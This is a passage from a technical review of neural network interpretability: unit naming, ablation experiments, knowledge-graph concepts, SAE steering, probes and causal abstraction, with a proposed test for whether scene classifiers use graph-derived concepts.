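Images of beds without pillows, or of pillows on sofas, can help show which of the two objects the unit responds to. *LINE* (2026) creates such images by using a generative model to remove the named object from a photograph while leaving the rest of the scene. If the unit's activation then falls, that is much better evidence for the name than a high activation on ordinary photographs. It doesn't show that the network uses the unit, though, which would require changing the unit and measuring the effect on the network's output.

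A graph adds another ambiguity because some of its concepts include others, as "furniture" includes "bed". If beds are the only furniture in the probing images, both names fit a unit equally well. Some scores separate the two poorly even when the images make it possible. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests whether scores fall when a concept's labels miss some images or include extra ones, which resembles choosing a name that is too narrow or too broad. In a late layer of a scene classifier, correlation fell in every case in both tests. AUC, which CoSy uses to judge names, fell in 88% of cases with missing labels but only 51% with extra ones.

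Ablation can help show whether a unit represents a broad concept or a narrower one. If a unit represents furniture in general, switching it off should affect how the network classifies offices and dining rooms as well as bedrooms. A knowledge graph can supply such predictions if it records where objects are usually found.

### Freiesleben's objection to dissection

Freiesleben objects that Network Dissection tests only the first of his two conditions. He also finds the evidence for that condition weak, because IoU scores were low even for the best units and many units could match the same concept. In one ResNet, up to 37 units matched "airplane".

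*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018), from the team behind Network Dissection, measured how switching off single units affected accuracy. In an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene, switching off a unit that responded to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it reduced accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Switching off a waterfall unit reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50%. Overall accuracy barely reflects these losses because each class is only one of 365.

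These losses were larger than those caused by random changes to the layer. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the layer's activation space, which did less damage to particular classes than removing single units. Switching off the five most important units for a class reduced its accuracy by about 28%, and the top ten by more than 40%, while random sets of units had a negligible effect.

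They also tested whether a unit's IoU scores for all the Broden concepts predict which class removing the unit will harm most. They trained a classifier on three networks and tested it on two others. It chose the right class for 38.67% of the units, far more than a random choice among 365 classes would. But the correlation between the unit's activation and the network's predictions for each class did almost as well, at 38.28%, a difference of only two of the 512 units in the test networks. A concept name therefore gives useful information about a unit's role, but hardly more than knowing which scenes activate the unit.

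Freiesleben is unconvinced by the 2018 results. He puts the average loss for a class at around 8%, and suggests that removing all 37 airplane units would probably have little effect on how well the ResNet recognises airplanes. This guess may be wrong because, as the toy network shows, removing redundant units together can do far more damage than the effects of removing each one alone would suggest.

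In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed larger groups from VGG-16, another scene classifier. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much damage each did to a class on the training images, then tested groups on new images. Each test asked the network to distinguish one type of scene from all the others, with guessing at 50%. For ski resorts, the results were:

| Units removed | Accuracy |
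|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 most important units for recognising ski resorts reduced accuracy over all classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The effect on ski resorts was larger than the drop in accuracy for that class, because accuracy for one class averages the share of ski resorts recognised and the share of other scenes rejected. If the network hardly ever mistook another scene for a ski resort, it recognised about 63% of ski resorts at first and 7% without the 20 units. The pattern held across classes, with an average accuracy of 53.0% after the top 20 units for each class were removed.

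Bau and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that small groups of units matter to particular classes. It is weaker evidence that the network uses the concepts those units are named after, because the researchers chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy, and then looked at what the units detected. The four most important units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, but almost any outdoor object would seem plausible for a ski resort. The experiment also did not test whether other snow units mattered.

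They reversed the order in a generator, a network that produces images instead of classifying them, by choosing units by name and then measuring their effect. Removing the 20 units that best matched "tree" reduced the area of trees in 10,000 generated pictures of churches by 53.3%. Buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls that trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky.

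Freiesleben's challenge was to find individual units that match concepts and whose removal destroys the concept's role in the prediction. The tree experiment comes close to meeting these two conditions, although it involved removing 20 units and nearly half the tree area remained. Freiesleben considers generators more promising than classifiers because creating an image requires a richer set of concepts than classifying one. The classifier results do not meet his challenge, but they show that units can have specific effects without being the only units that carry a concept.

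### Core concepts from ConceptNet

None of these experiments took concepts from a knowledge graph. Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024) come closest to a causal test of knowledge-graph concepts in *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*. They mainly studied a ResNet-18 on ADE20K, and repeated parts of the work with other networks and with OpenSurfaces, a dataset in which annotators had marked materials and other surface properties.

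They begin by listing the core concepts of each scene. For a bedroom, these might include a bed, a nightstand and a lamp. The broader kind of list contains every concept that ConceptNet relates to the scene and that also appears in the dataset's annotations for it:

$$K_y = R(y) \cap C_y$$

$R(y)$ is the set of concepts related to scene $y$ in the graph, and $C_y$ is the set annotated in its images. A narrower list includes the two most common annotated concepts as candidates, whether or not they are in the graph, and keeps only concepts found in a minimum share of the scene's images. This minimum is the highest that still gives every scene a different list.

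Guan and colleagues then find the concepts that units detect in each image by comparing the units' activations with human-drawn masks. Their method therefore needs labelled masks as well as a graph. It also uses annotations to build the core lists.

The next step is to explain the network's mistakes. If it calls a bedroom a utility room, the detected concepts $L$ should cover more of the utility room's core list than of the bedroom's:

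$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|L \cap K|}{|K|}$$

With the broader lists, and counting every concept with any overlap as detected, this was true for 78.5% of mistakes. When the lists simply contained each scene's ten most common concepts, the figure was 43.0%. This looks like a large advantage for ConceptNet, but the length of the lists may explain much of it. Guan and colleagues also report a difference score:

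$$\text{difference} = \frac{|L \setminus K|}{|K|}$$

The difference score counts the detected concepts missing from the core list. Coverage and difference add up to $|L| / |K|$, the number of detected concepts divided by the length of the core list, so both can be higher for the predicted scene only if that scene has a shorter list. By the published definitions, the difference score was higher for the predicted scene in 87.3% of mistakes. At least 66% of mistakes must therefore have had a shorter list for the predicted scene, and a shorter list is easier to cover.

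The ten-concept lists avoid this problem. They matched the predicted scene better in 43.0% of the network's mistakes, the true scene better in 19.1%, and both equally in the remaining 38%. This suggests that the detected concepts reflect the network's mistakes, but it does not show that the graph improves the explanation.

### What the 23% and 26% measure

Guan and colleagues also use the graph to merge similar labels, such as "armchair" and "chair". They call this concept filtering. They turn ConceptNet's nodes into embeddings based on the graph's relations, and group nearby concepts under a single name. The baseline was the same network with the original labels. Their abstract describes the improvement as a gain of over 23 points, but they calculate it as

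$$\frac{\text{IoU after merging} - \text{IoU before}}{\text{IoU before}}$$

A relative gain of 23% would raise an IoU of 0.10 to about 0.123, not 0.33. The gain ranged from 17% to 26%, depending on the embedding method and the number of groups. Merging changed the labels but not the network, so a higher score shows a closer association between them, not that the network uses the concept more. Merging also changed the size of the masks, so a comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the gain came from ConceptNet.

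The claim that core concepts improve performance by over 26% comes from one of three quite different experiments:

| What they changed | Baseline | Result on ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off units associated with concepts outside the core list | Original ResNet-18 | About 1.3% improvement |
| Retrained the network to predict core concepts as well as scenes | ResNet-18 trained on scenes alone | 3.27% improvement |
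| Trained a separate classifier on explanation scores and the network's hidden activations | Original ResNet-18, 52.96% accuracy | 67.11% accuracy |

Accuracy rose from 52.96% to 67.11%, a gain of 14.15 points, or 26.7% of the original accuracy. On OpenSurfaces, the separate classifier raised accuracy only from 29.26% to 32.27%. Neither gain came from editing units.

The gain on ADE20K may also depend on information that the original network never received. The explanation scores use the detected concepts, which come from comparing activations with human masks of the same image. If Guan and colleagues computed the scores for test images this way, their classifier received information from those masks. Training another classifier on the hidden activations alone would show how much the scores contributed.

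Only the first experiment in the table is an ablation. Guan and colleagues scored each unit by the number of its detected concepts that were in the scene's core list, minus the number that were not. Accuracy fell when they switched off units with high scores and rose when they switched off 20 units with low scores. The narrower core lists worked better for both ablations.

However, they describe testing the high-scoring units on images that the network had classified correctly, where accuracy can only fall, and the low-scoring units on misclassified images, where it can only rise. Switching off random units would move accuracy in the same directions, and they report no comparison with random units. The results are therefore compatible with the graph having identified important units, but do not establish that it did.

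### Units that respond and units that act

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) examines whether the sparse autoencoder features that respond to a concept are also the ones that affect the output, using two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. Steering means amplifying a feature to push the model's text towards a concept.

For each feature, they listed the 20 words or word fragments that it would promote most if the model turned the feature directly into output. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating words that appear in this list. To get the output score, they amplified the feature while the model processed a neutral prompt and measured the change in

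$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the listed word that the model ranks highest, $r$ is its rank, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Late layers had the opposite pattern, and few features scored highly on both.

One feature responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school". Another feature promoted words for hair, with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair, although words for hair did not activate it.

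A feature can have a low output score even if the model uses it. The model apparently uses the "primary" feature to predict what comes after "primary", such as "school", but the feature scores badly because the test checks for "primary" itself. Similarly, a bed unit in a scene classifier should make "bedroom" more likely, not "bed". A low score still means that a name based on activations is a bad guide to what amplifying the feature will do.

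Selecting features by output score improved steering, though by less than the two- to threefold gain in the paper's abstract suggests. That figure compares the selected features with scores that another team had published. Arad and colleagues got better results than that team even before they selected features:

| Layer | Published score | Their own run, all features | Features with an output score of at least 0.1 |
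|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

Compared with their own run, the improvement was about 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The last column also leaves out concepts whose features failed the selection, so it does not show how well the method would work on an arbitrary concept. In a separate test, removing random features instead of low-scoring ones brought no significant improvement, which suggests that the output score contains useful information.

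Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, found a similar difference in image classifiers. They measure a unit's contribution to the output instead of its activation alone. In its simplest form, the contribution of unit $j$ is

$$c_j = h_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

where $h_j$ is its activation and $y$ is the network's score for a class. In the toy network that ignores $u_2$, both units have an activation of 1, but $u_1$ contributes 2 and $u_2$ contributes 0. When the units share the work, each contributes 2, even though switching off either one would not change the answer. A contribution can also be negative, so a very active unit may be evidence against the class.

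Melander and colleagues applied a more accurate version of this calculation to a ResNet-50, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of sparse autoencoders on the contributions and another on the activations, then used the features most correlated with each class to choose channels to remove. The network lost its ability to recognise a class after fewer removals when the channels were chosen by contribution rather than by activation. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

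Unsurprisingly, a measure based on the output predicts effects on the output. But Network Dissection, concept induction and CLIP-Dissect all choose names using activations, so they leave out the information about the output that made this method more effective.

### Information the network does not use

A probe can also find information at a point in the network where that information has no effect. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid without errors. This type of network has separate activations for each image patch and for a summary token, which it uses to produce its answer. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one image's run into another's. If copying activations from an image with two shapes into the run for an image with one shape changes the answer from 1 to 2, those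 activations affect the count.

A layer where a concept is easy to read may be the wrong place to intervene. In the final layers, probes could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the patches that contained objects, but copying those patches' activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse, yet copying activations from the same patches could change the answer. Probes could read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but that token affected the answer only in the final layers. The task was artificial, and a more flexible probe might have read more from the middle layers.

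In language models, a concept can also be readable in places where changing it does not affect the output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a model infers whether its conversation partner is an expert. The inference was most readable at layer 8, where changing it had no effect, and it influenced the output only from about layer 36. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) trained probes on Chameleon-7B to distinguish spatial problems from logical ones. The full probes did about as well as possible in every layer, but interventions worked only in a small region, so a researcher could not have used the probes to find that region.

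### Stricter tests for probes

Part of the problem is that a probe can learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. The Chameleon probes took 4,096 numbers as input and had only 500 examples. A linear classifier with more inputs than examples can almost always fit any set of labels, even random ones, so its accuracy on the examples it learned from is nearly worthless as evidence. Accuracy on new examples is more informative, but it doesn't rule out that the probe learned the concept itself.

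A control task measures this. Suppose a probe detects furniture with 95% accuracy. The researcher lists many kinds of object, including beds, chairs, dogs and bicycles, and picks a random group of the same size as the furniture group. Every picture of a given kind gets the same label, so the probe can apply what it learns to new pictures. But since the group is arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by learning separately which kinds belong to it. The difference in accuracy is called selectivity:

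$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the concept} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If the probe gets 93% on the random group as well as on furniture, the layer distinguishes kinds of object, but there is little evidence that it has a general concept of furniture. An accuracy of 60% on the random group would make the furniture result much stronger evidence for that concept. This comparison would be useful for concepts like "motor vehicle", whose examples come from many subclasses in a graph.

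Control tasks make evidence of readability stricter, but say nothing about use. A perfect bed detector that the network ignores could pass them easily.

### Comparing the network with a causal model

Causal abstraction sets a standard for showing that a network uses a concept. A researcher writes down a simple causal model of how the network is thought to reach its answer and specifies which units carry each of the model's variables. Intervening on those units should then have the same effects as intervening on the corresponding variables.

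Suppose the model has two variables, one for a bed and one for medical equipment. A bed without equipment means a bedroom, a bed with equipment means a hospital room, and no bed means some other room. The researcher runs a base image $x$ through the network, but replaces the activations of the bed units $u$ with those from a source image $x'$. The network $N$ should then give the same answer as the causal model $M$ with its bed variable replaced in the same way:

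$$N_{u \leftarrow u(x')}(x) = M_{\text{bed} \leftarrow \text{bed}(x')}(x)$$

For example, the model makes these predictions:

| Base image | Source image | Answer after copying the bed units |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital room | Office | Some other room |
| Hospital room | Bedroom | Hospital room |
| Office | Hospital room | Bedroom |

The last two rows make this test stricter than ablation. If the units carried information about the whole scene instead of just the bed, copying them from a hospital room into an office might make the network answer "hospital room". The share of image pairs on which the network and the model agree measures how well the explanation fits.

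An ontology could supply the causal model. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did something similar with their artificial trains: they changed the network's activations and checked whether its answers followed the ontology. For photographs, the rules would have exceptions, since some hospital rooms have no visible equipment. A good fit would also not prove that the concept names are the only possible ones, because the variables might fit the same rules under a different interpretation, as in reasoning shortcuts.

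### An experiment with a prediction from the graph

A more direct test would use the knowledge graph to predict which classes an ablation harms most. If the graph records that beds are found in bedrooms, hotel rooms and hospital rooms, then switching off the bed units should reduce accuracy on those classes more than on kitchens or beaches. The network could be a classifier trained on the 365 scene types that Bau and colleagues used. The test needs scene labels but no outlines of beds, so it would also work for unit names derived from unlabelled probing images.

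The researcher would fix the details before switching anything off:

1. Choose the bed units with one set of images, using a fixed rule such as the ten best matches.
2. List the scene classes that the graph connects with "bed", using fixed relations and a fixed number of steps.
3. Replace the activations of the chosen units with their averages, and measure the fall in accuracy for every class on new images.
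4. Subtract the average fall in the unconnected classes from the average fall in the connected ones:

$$D = \bar d_{\text{connected}} - \bar d_{\text{unconnected}}$$

If accuracy fell by an average of 18 points in the connected classes and 1 point in the others, $D$ would be 17. To interpret this, the researcher needs to know what $D$ would be if the names or the graph were wrong.

The first comparison should be with removing random units from the same layer that have similar average activations and weights, since Zhou and colleagues found that removing units with larger weights tends to do more damage. A stricter comparison would use units that respond to bedrooms as strongly as the bed units do but have other names, such as "curtain". If removing those did the same damage, the name "bed" would add no information beyond which scenes activate the unit.

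Shuffling the graph's labels tests whether the result depends on the graph's particular connections. The researcher keeps the measured damage but gives "bed" the list of scenes that belongs to another concept with about as many connections, such as "stove" or "tree". Repeating this with many concepts shows how large $D$ tends to be when the connections are wrong. This comparison would show whether the result is due to scenes that are easy to damage and appear on many lists.

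*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) offers a good precedent for testing whether the damage is specific. It studied a network that solves number puzzles, using 1,000 positions in which two cells each had only one possible digit. Replacing the activations of the neurons for one cell with their averages lowered the score of its correct digit by 11.4, while the score for the other cell rose by 0.66. The scene experiment could run the same test on pairs of concepts. Removing the bed units should impair recognition of bedrooms but not kitchens, and removing the stove units should impair recognition of kitchens but not bedrooms.

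Testing a single concept would not be enough. Each scene has only 100 validation images in the collection that Bau and colleagues used, so a fall of a few points in one class could easily be chance. Testing 50 or more concepts would give a much more reliable average. It would also help to remove groups of units of different sizes, because a small effect from removing one unit might only mean that other units can replace it.

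Even a large $D$ would not show whether the units detect beds or pillows, since the two appear in many of the same rooms. Edited photographs could help distinguish them. If a bedroom photograph is edited to remove the bed but keep the pillows, true bed units should contribute little, so switching them off should have much less effect than in the original photograph.

The 2018 results suggest that the graph would get some predictions right, since removing the bed unit damaged the network's recognition of bedrooms. But it damaged recognition of youth hostels even more, and a graph that connects beds with bedrooms but not with hostels would miss this. A table of how often each object appears in each scene might predict the damage better, although it would require the labels that the graph is supposed to replace. The graph would be a useful substitute if it predicted the damage nearly as well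 as the table. If it did much worse, the network would probably be relying on regularities in its training pictures that the graph does not record.
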